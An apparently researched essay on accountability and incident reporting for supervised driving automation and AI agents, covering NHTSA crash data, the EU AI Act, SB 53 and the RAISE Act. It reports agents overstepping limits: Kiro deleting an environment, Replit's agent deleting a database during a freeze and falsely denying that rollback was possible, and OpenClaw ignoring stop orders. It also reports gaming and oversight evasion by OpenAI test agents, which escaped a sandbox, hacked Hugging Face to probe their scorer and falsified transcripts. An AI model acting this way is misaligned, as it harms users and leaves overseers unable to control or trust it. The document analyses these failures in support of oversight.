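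The companies' terms assign checking to the user, at the end of that chain. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use told users to evaluate output before relying on it, "including using human review as appropriate". Anthropic's consumer terms told users not to rely on Claude's outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". This advice is reasonable for a written answer but makes less sense for an action that takes effect at once, because the user can confirm it was correct only after the agent has done it. The advice fits even less well when there are automated reviewers, because the vendor then does part of the checking, but terms like these still assign it to the user.

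Such terms are also agreements between a company and its customer, in this case the shop. The shop's own customers never signed them, so the terms would not ordinarily prevent them from suing.

The clearest public dispute over fault involves Amazon, which both built the agent and used it in its own cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to delete the environment it was working in and recreate it.

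Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the event affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon added that Kiro, by default, asks for authorization before it acts.

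Amazon and the newspaper disagree less about the events than about what to call them. An agent can make a destructive choice, and loose permissions can let that choice take effect. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same environment, but an engineer fixing a small problem would be unlikely to start by deleting everything. If the newspaper's account is correct, the agent's judgment was therefore part of the cause. "User error" is also an odd label when the user is an employee whose employer controls access. Amazon responded by introducing mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which suggests that the missing safeguard was the organization's responsibility.

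### Does being answerable make people careful?

One argument for holding supervisors responsible is that it makes them check more carefully. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested this in flight simulators. Volunteers monitored instruments with help from an automated aid that was usually right. Sometimes the aid failed to report a problem, and sometimes it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted.

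In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those who were not. Accountability can therefore reduce errors, at least in a short session where people know in advance what they will have to explain.

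But when Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues ran a similar experiment with airline pilots in 1998, telling the pilots that they were accountable made no measurable difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but it is much harder for an employer to create that feeling than to tell someone they are responsible.

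Adding a second person did not help either in another experiment from 2000, *Automation Bias and Errors*. Pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automation had missed, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found much the same among professional aircrews in 2001. These results fit diffusion of responsibility, since each member of a pair can assume that the other is checking, though both may simply trust the machine.

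The result complicates the NTSB's criticism of Uber for removing the second operator. A second person might not have noticed Herzberg any sooner than an attentive Vasquez would have. But the volunteers in these experiments were not watching television, and few people would do so at the wheel with a colleague beside them, so the second operator's main value may have been in keeping the first from getting distracted.

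The experiments also suggest why the threat of punishment did so little to deter phone use in Tempe. Uber's operators knew they could be fired for using a phone. But Uber seldom checked, so operators had little reason to expect that anyone would ask them to explain a particular glance at a phone.

### Green's objection

If supervisors often fail, a law that requires supervision may make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, reviews 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms that governments use for decisions such as whom to detain before trial. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a questionable algorithm and point to the official who has the final say. The vendor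 and the agency can then blame that official if the system fails.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the decision.

Defenders of oversight rules reasonably reply that, without a named person, a victim may face several organizations that each blame another. Naming someone gives the victim a person to hold to account and the firm a reason to train and equip that person properly.

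How well this reply works depends on who employs the supervisor. Employers are generally liable for their workers' negligence on the job, so an injured person can often hold the company liable for the employee's mistake. Uber, which employed Vasquez, paid a settlement. A Tesla owner is a customer, so blaming him lets the people he hurts recover money only from his insurance and savings. To hold Tesla liable, they must show that the product was defective or that its warnings were inadequate, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to do. Holding the driver responsible, as supervised deployment does, therefore gives the maker little incentive to prevent harm unless product liability law adds one.

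The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim compensation for certain kinds of harm caused by a defect without proving that the maker was negligent. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

### What Article 14 demands

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the organization using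 the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

This meets some of Green's concerns, because the company that designs the system and the organization that uses it both have duties, so the overseer is not left to manage alone. But being aware of a bias does not remove it, and the article does not require a test of how many errors overseers catch. A provider could build a clear display and a stop button, and overseers could still approve almost everything.

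For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's findings on crews are a reason for caution about this rule. The Act requires the two people to verify the match separately, which should help if neither can see the other's answer, but both may still trust the same machine.

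Under the Act, these duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into certain regulated products. Under that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone.

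Even then, it will not cover most of the products that companies now release under supervision. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle-approval rules, and a coding agent is not classed as high-risk just because it can delete a database.

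## Are crashes of supervised cars reported well enough to learn from?

Engineers and regulators can learn from a crash only if information about it reaches them. The car has to record what happened, the maker has to find out and report it, the regulator has to publish the report, and somebody has to investigate. In the United States, information is lost at each of these stages. Regulators have still learned enough to bring about a major recall, and Tesla knows much more than they do.

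### What the car records

Nearly all new American cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data in a crash. Federal rules do not require the recorder to show whether automation was steering. A rule change in December 2024 lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 but did not add this requirement. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, had planned to consider adding it, but dropped the plan in 2025.

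Makers therefore decide what to save. Ford's Mustang Mach-E had several recording modules, but the NTSB found large gaps in what they saved from the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of early 2024. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module saved nothing. Ford suggested that the impact had cut the power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights still flashing, and investigators never established why the data was missing. In Philadelphia, the module worked, but Ford had designed it to keep only two seconds of data from before a crash, too little to show how the car ahead had moved before it swerved around the stopped vehicles.

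The investigators needed Ford's help to retrieve the data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Police may well record a similar crash as an ordinary one.

The European Union is stricter. Since July 2024, it has required every new passenger car to record the state of its accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. These systems include adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering, the two components of a Level 2 system.

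### How the maker finds out

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB asked about it. Both cars could send data to Ford wirelessly, but the data did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency-call feature reached 911, but the crash data Ford received did not show whether BlueCruise was active.

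Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, and listed telematics as its source for only two. Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the industry's total, and listed telematics for 83% of them. Yet Level 2 systems are common in other makes. Among 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla, 54% had both lane centering and adaptive cruise control. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably does not show the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

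Better detection probably does not explain all of Tesla's lead in reported crashes. Without the crashes it found through telematics, Tesla would still have reported about 415, more than four times the 99 reported by the next-highest maker. Tesla owners may use their systems much more or crash more often per mile.

A maker has to report a crash only once it learns of it, and it doesn't have to install equipment that detects crashes. A maker with poor detection therefore reports fewer crashes and can look safer. In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes. The NTSB also wanted the cars to record whether the Level 2 system was available and what alerts the driver received.

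### What a maker must report

Makers report these crashes under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. IIHS (2026) describes it as the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 2 crash on a public road counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it, and if at least one of these things happened:

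- someone died
- someone went to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed in any vehicle involved

The maker must then report the crash within five days of learning about it, even if the allegations are unverified. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA chose a 30-second window to allow for the handover from car to driver and for possible confusion about which of them is driving. A shorter window would leave out more crashes in which the system created the danger and the driver took over too late. But a car at 60 mph travels half a mile in 30 seconds, so the order also covers crashes in which the driver had been in full control for some time. A report therefore does not establish that the automation caused the crash.

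Until June 2025, makers also had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle had to be towed away. NHTSA dropped that criterion for Level 2 cars but kept it for cars with higher levels of automation. If a Level 2 car drifts into a guardrail and needs a tow truck, but no airbag goes off and nobody is hurt, the maker no longer has to report it, even if the same fault could kill someone on another road. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* argued that the government should strengthen the program instead.

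The 2025 version also gave makers more time to report the worst crashes, which had been due within one day. NHTSA said it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations. That is sensible for an agency that cannot investigate everything, but the change makes it harder to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025.

NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports, and its last approval, in March 2023, was for three years. It requested another three years in May 2026 (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). Most of the 14 public comments supported an extension, though many also proposed changes. NHTSA did not change the order, but said it planned to turn it into a regulation. The current order requires reports until April 2028.

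### Reports that came months late

Tesla's crash detection has failed too. In October 2025, NHTSA began an audit of the company because it had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the letter that opened the audit, lists more than 100 of these reports. NHTSA asked Tesla about computer outages and car parts that may have failed to send data. The agency also understood that Tesla had found that some of its data sources were not identifying crashes as intended, and had started searching older data for missed crashes.

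Some of the delays may not have broken the rules. The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of a crash, and Tesla may not have known about a crash if the car never sent its data. It is less clear whether data counts as notice if it reached Tesla's computers but nobody examined it. In either case, NHTSA got the information months after the crashes, when owners may already have been driving with newer software.

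The letter also asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people. *The Independent* had written about the crash in September 2025, and Tesla blamed it on a drunk driver. The order covers crashes that a maker learns of from the press or a lawsuit, even if the maker's own data do not confirm that the system was on.

### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but a maker can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. Since Tesla files about 85% of the Level 2 reports, the public cannot read what happened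 in most of the crashes in the database. Makers must still give NHTSA the full text.

Tesla says disclosure would harm it financially because competitors could use the information to judge its progress. That is plausible for some details, such as the software version, but a competitor would probably gain little from reading that a car had failed to stop at a stop sign.

Tesla has released some crash narratives. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* covers the reports that Tesla unredacted in May 2026, all from its robotaxi service in Austin. Tesla files these reports under the rules for automation above Level 2, but each car had a safety monitor.

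In six of the 17 crashes, the Tesla was standing still when another road user hit it. In six others, the car bumped or scraped something stationary, such as a utility pole or a trailer hitch. In two more, a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a metal fence or a construction barricade. A count alone would not have shown these differences. The last two crashes are especially relevant to supervised deployment because the person brought in to help caused them.

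Journalists have had to work out what happened in the Level 2 crashes by matching redacted reports to public accounts. A redacted report still gives the city, month, road, car model, speed and time. Electrek compares these with police and press accounts and checks that no other crash that month fits. By mid-October 2026, it had matched nine reports to deaths that the public accounts had not connected with Autopilot or FSD. In Moraine, Ohio, where a motorcyclist died, news outlets had not even identified the car as a Tesla. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more.

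Matching can reveal similarities that local news reports miss. In Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, a Tesla Model 3 had stopped in a highway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed its driver. In both cases, Tesla told NHTSA that the system was engaged. The similarity could be a coincidence, and the system may not have stopped the car even if it was engaged. The driver could have been at fault, or ill, as police thought possible in another of the nine cases, in Clute, Texas. The withheld narratives might help distinguish between these explanations.

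According to NHTSA, some companies' entries in the published data also classified Level 2 systems as higher-level automation, or the reverse. The agency says it is working with the companies to correct this.

### Counts without miles

A complete list of crashes would still not show how safe a system is. The number of crashes that a maker reports is

*C* = *R* × *M* × *s*,

where *R* is the rate of reportable crashes per mile with the system on, *M* is the number of miles driven with it on, and *s* is the share of those crashes that the maker discovers and reports. The federal database gives only *C*.

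Tesla's count of reported crashes through 2025 was about 70 times Ford's. If Tesla's customers had driven 20 times as many miles with their systems on, and Tesla had reported a share of its crashes 3.5 times as large, the two companies would have had the same crash rate per mile. The 20 and 3.5 are invented, but the database doesn't rule them out, and other values would make either company look much worse.

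The missing mileage is exposure data, meaning figures on how much people use a system. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies report miles driven with automation on. The NTSB closed that request in March 2026 and classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Two months later, NHTSA again declined to add mileage to the order. NHTSA said the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that the agency could request mileage during an investigation.

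That is a good answer for defects, because a single well-documented crash can show that a car does not brake for stopped vehicles, whatever the crash rate. But deciding whether a system is safe enough for wider release requires knowing the crash rate.

Without mileage data, crash reports are hard to use even as an early warning. By autumn 2026, Electrek put Tesla's total at nearly 4,000 crashes, far more than the NTSB's count through the previous December. The increase could reflect heavier use of the systems, worse software or Tesla clearing its backlog of late reports. Electrek and the NTSB may also have counted differently.

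### Crashes that drivers prevent

The order also leaves out every failure that a driver corrected in time, because NHTSA decided that reporting near misses would burden the companies. That concern is reasonable, since many takeovers are routine, but without near misses the crash count is a poor guide to the quality of the software.

Suppose a system makes *F* dangerous errors in a year and drivers catch a share *d* of them. The number of crashes is

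*F* × (1 − *d*).

Anyone who sees only the number of crashes can miss changes in both the cars and their drivers. Suppose the cars make 1,000 errors and drivers catch 99% of them, which leaves ten crashes. If an update doubles the errors to 2,000, but the frequent scares make drivers more alert and they catch 99.5%, there are still ten crashes. There are also ten if a better version makes only 500 errors but drivers relax and catch 98%.

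A regulator therefore cannot tell from a steady crash count whether drivers still need to supervise. It would need to know how often drivers prevented a crash.

### Investigations and a recall

Even with these gaps, NHTSA has been able to act. In 2021, it began investigating Autopilot after Teslas repeatedly struck emergency vehicles. The investigation led to a recall in December 2023, in which Tesla updated the software to better detect and alert inattentive drivers (Reuters, May 2026). NHTSA says that Level 2 reports under the order have informed "numerous" investigations. It also uses car owners' complaints and press stories, and checks the companies' filings against these and police reports.

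The order was new when the Autopilot investigation began, so NHTSA probably learned of many of those collisions in other ways. Crashes into fire engines are hard to overlook because emergency workers are often there to see them. Federal regulators are much less likely to notice a crash into a tree on an empty road unless the car's maker reports it.

In May 2026, Reuters counted four active NHTSA investigations into FSD and Autopilot. One concerned dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. In another, NHTSA was examining whether the 2023 Autopilot update had worked. The agency was also investigating at least nine incidents, including a fatal crash, in which FSD failed when fog, sun glare or similar conditions reduced visibility. Electrek wrote in autumn 2026 that Tesla was still under investigation for how it reported crashes.

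The red-light investigation concerns a kind of failure that the order can easily miss, because a car that runs a red light without hitting anything has not had a reportable crash. Its owner can still complain to NHTSA, so complaints can reveal some near misses, but only if the driver notices the error and reports it.

The process is also slow. Nearly five years after NHTSA opened its first Autopilot investigation, it was still checking whether the remedy had worked.

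### What Tesla's own staff saw

Tesla does collect video of near misses. Reuters interviewed a former Tesla self-driving engineer and nine former "data labelers", who had annotated video from customers' cars to train FSD. The labelers worked in a Utah office with hundreds of others and passed problems on to engineers. They said they regularly saw FSD fail to pull over for emergency vehicles or to leave motorcyclists enough room. Some said they had seen cars fail to brake on highway exits, including one that hit a concrete wall.

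A separate team in Palo Alto, California, informally called the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians. Two former employees told Reuters they had seen clips in which FSD failed to recognize people in crosswalks and the driver took over at the last second. In those cases, the driver prevented harm and Tesla got a record of the failure, which is how supervised deployment is supposed to work.

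Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. Seven of the labelers, who had watched FSD closely, said they would not trust it to drive them. That is a serious warning, but their job was to look at problems, so their accounts show what kinds of failure occurred, not how often.

Tesla had a more useful measurement, the number of miles FSD cars drove between driver interventions, which it displayed on two large screens in its Utah office. One former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market", without consistent improvement. Unlike the federal data, this figure accounts for mileage and includes failures that did not end in a crash. However, it also rises if drivers become less attentive and intervene less.

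Tesla did not always act promptly on the evidence it had. Five former employees said that clips regularly showed FSD speeding and that people higher up treated this as a low priority. Four said managers often started new projects in response to news stories or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. One project, on railroad crossings, followed news reports that FSD cars were failing to stop at them. Public information can therefore influence what a company fixes, even when the company has far more information of its own.

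| Information | Tesla | NHTSA | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Those it learns of | Those Tesla reports, plus complaints and press stories | Reports without the narrative |
| Miles driven with the system on | Its own records | On request, during an investigation | Totals that Tesla chooses to publish |
| Near misses | Video from customers' cars | Mainly complaints, unless it requests more | What drivers post online |

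Tesla can also choose which details to publish. Within days of the Katy crash, its head of AI correctly announced that the driver had overridden the system. But Tesla has kept the narratives redacted in its reports on the nine deaths that Electrek matched. If a company gives details mainly when the driver was at fault, people will blame drivers too often, even if everything it publishes is true.

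## How do the failures of AI agents come to light?

When an AI agent deletes the wrong files, the only sign may be that the files are gone, whereas a car crash leaves wreckage and often a police report. In the best-documented cases, the user who lost the files was the first to find out, and the public heard about it because that user posted on social media.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

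In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). He was meant to supervise the agent by approving its changes, but this requirement was only an instruction to the agent, and evidently nothing in the software enforced it.

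Lemkin questioned the agent and posted screenshots of its answers on X on July 18. The agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said that it had "panicked". It also wrongly told him that he could not restore an earlier version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data, as Fortune (2025) reported, and wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still save.

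Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered on X two days later. His reply began "We saw Jason's post" and called the deletion "unacceptable". He offered a refund and said that Replit was separating customers' live databases from their development databases, improving its rollback system and building a "planning-only" mode that would let users work with the agent without risking live code. The separation is probably the most valuable change because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction and the user isn't watching.

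This case supports the evidence claim, because the failure reached people who could fix it and they began to do so within days. But news of the failure spread through a public complaint from a customer with a large following. Masad's wording suggests that Replit also learned of the deletion from that complaint, although its staff may have seen it in their own records first.

### An inbox and a year of lecture notes

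On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her real email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent started deleting emails without waiting for her. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the instruction to wait was apparently lost as the agent fit all that mail into the model's working memory.

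Unlike Lemkin, Yue caught the failure while it was still happening, but she couldn't stop it right away. The agent carried on after she told it to stop, and she could not halt it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". She then published the story herself on X and called it a "rookie mistake". That put the emphasis on what users should do differently, whereas Masad had promised to change the product. OpenClaw was running on her own machine, so there may have been no company that could see the whole session, as Replit could.

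An agent's account of its own failure is a poor substitute for a record of what it did. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. That answer is hard to reconcile with the instruction having dropped out of its memory, and the agent may only have been agreeing with an angry user. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback.

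On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he got them back only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Cross also describes a case from September in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although the developer had told it to change only a test copy. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the September case as an allegation. At the reported rate, a developer who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000 files.

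### What users don't notice

Deleted files are about the easiest failure to spot, because their owner eventually looks for them. But when an agent sends a private document to a stranger or leaves the refunds out of a customer's balance, everything on the user's screen may look normal.

Outside security researchers sometimes find these less visible problems. After companies launched browser agents, for example, researchers showed that attackers could steer some of these agents with prompt injections. Researchers can find a weakness before anyone exploits it, and they usually tell the company before they tell the public. But they look for what an attacker could do, so they are less likely to notice an agent misunderstanding its user's request.

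Journalists also bring failures to light, but they depend on insiders who are willing to talk, as with the interruption at Amazon that involved its coding agent Kiro. No regulator appears to have been the first to learn of any of these failures, partly because hardly anyone is required to report them to a regulator.

### What companies must report

Three recent laws matter most here. The EU's AI Act places one duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring (Article 73), and another on makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk" (Article 55). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

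| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | Little effect until the high-risk rules begin, now planned for December 2027 |
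| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same kinds of incident | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

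The two states define a critical safety incident in nearly identical terms. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds. Two require a death or bodily injury, caused in one case by a developer losing control of a model and in the other by someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

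New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has learned enough to reasonably believe so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened registration for large developers in November as it prepares to enforce the law, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up an enforcement team.

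Very little of this will reach the public. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymized yearly summary. New York's reports are exempt too, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and the state's first summary is due in 2028. Even with Tesla's redactions, the public can see the place, month and speed of each crash. A yearly total of AI incidents without company names would not let anyone match a report to a known event.

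### The Replit case under these laws

If Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database today, nobody in California would have to report it. Nobody was hurt or killed, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The agent did tell Lemkin something false about the rollback, but the law's clause on deception covers deceiving the model's developer, and Lemkin was a customer. The duty to report also falls on whoever trained the model, so a company that builds an agent on someone else's model, as many do, has no duty under this law even if the agent causes a disaster.

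The RAISE Act would give the same result once it takes effect. In the EU, Article 73 would not apply because Replit's agent would not count as high-risk. Article 55 could apply to the maker of the underlying model if the deletion counted as serious harm to property. That would be hard to argue because the owner got the data back, but the answer would be less clear if the data had been lost for good.

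Other laws might still apply. Under EU data protection law, for example, an organization may have to report the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. But that duty falls mainly on the organization responsible for the data, which here would be the agent's user, and the report goes to a privacy regulator that is not collecting evidence about agents.

The incidents involving Yue's inbox and Baude's lecture notes would not qualify either. Users don't have to report incidents, but they can do so confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which is open to the public as well as to developers. However, the portal is for critical safety incidents, which do not include the deletion of a syllabus.

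These high thresholds are reasonable for state laws about catastrophes, because an emergency office that received a report for every lost file would soon stop reading them. But agents have no equivalent of the rule that carmakers must report any Level 2 crash in which an airbag goes off, even if nobody is hurt. If a company's agents ignored thousands of customers' instructions to wait, the company would not have to tell any of these authorities as long as the damage in each case was modest.

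### Databases built from the news

Volunteers and international organizations have tried to fill the gap. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly links to news stories, and its editors group stories about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that scans the news automatically and uses AI to classify and summarize the results.

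Both show what kinds of failure occur, but they can also repeat mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, says the deletion led to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered his data. News stories also contain errors. When the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026, Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly described Anthropic as its operator, so a count of incidents by company based on that article would have blamed the wrong company.

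The larger problem is that whether a failure becomes news depends partly on who it happens to and how good a story it makes. Lemkin runs a well-known business community, Yue works on AI safety at Meta, and Baude is a prominent legal scholar. Each had an audience, and two of the stories had obvious appeal because an alignment director's agent disobeyed her and a professor lost a year of notes after a request about page numbers. A bookkeeper whose agent scrambles a spreadsheet has the same problem but is unlikely to make the news.

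News value also changes over time. An agent that wiped a database was a novelty in 2025. If such failures become common, editors will lose interest, and the number of recorded incidents could fall while the number of real ones rises. Recorded incidents could also rise while real ones fall, because a single famous case may send reporters looking for others. A trend in these incident databases is therefore weak evidence about whether agents are getting safer.

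Some collectors of incidents search more widely. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it has reason both to look hard for such cases and to make them sound alarming. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without data on how much agents are used.

The true number is probably far higher. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents went beyond what their users had authorized in 19.2% of several thousand test runs, according to SmarterArticles. These tests differ from ordinary use, and many oversteps do no harm. But if the rate in ordinary use were only a hundredth of the test rate, agents would still overstep in about 1,900 of every million sessions.

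### Six days inside OpenAI

The most thorough public account of misbehaving agents comes from an incident that involved no customers. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got out through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

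The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to notice the intrusion. It shut the intrusion down and announced it on July 16, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only days after Hugging Face had stopped it. OpenAI then disclosed its role publicly and let in three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, for a total of six days.

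*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) shows how much outsiders can establish when they have access. The investigators read messages the agents had left for one another and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat.

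Access also let the investigators correct OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the agents thought Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Securing the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack, because they had already found a way to generate them. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

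The investigators could also test how complete their evidence was, which no one outside a company can do with press reports. OpenAI at first gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a broader set. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

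The investigation also had serious limits. OpenAI restricted it to the period from June 26 to July 13 and excluded both its own response and the agents' later break-in to its systems. It could redact anything not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators wrote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stood by their findings. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

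Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The terms of the investigation excluded the question of what the company knew at that point and what it did about it. Reuters later revealed another incident from May, in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website.

The case is relevant to how the public learns of a failure that a company could have kept to itself. It is not direct evidence about supervised public use, because no user was there to approve a command or press stop, and ordinary customers do not get the models with the hacking filters off.

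### Why the hack was not reportable

A California official told state lawmakers in August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground for a report was the law's clause on deception. Some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one they had run. The clause exempts behavior in tests "designed to elicit" it, but a hacking test is arguably not designed to elicit falsified records. However, the behavior would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the state did not treat it that way.

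The case has shifted opinion but has not yet changed the law. OpenAI, which supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the chief executive of Hugging Face had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days earlier. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals that include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California is carrying out SB 53, likewise say the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

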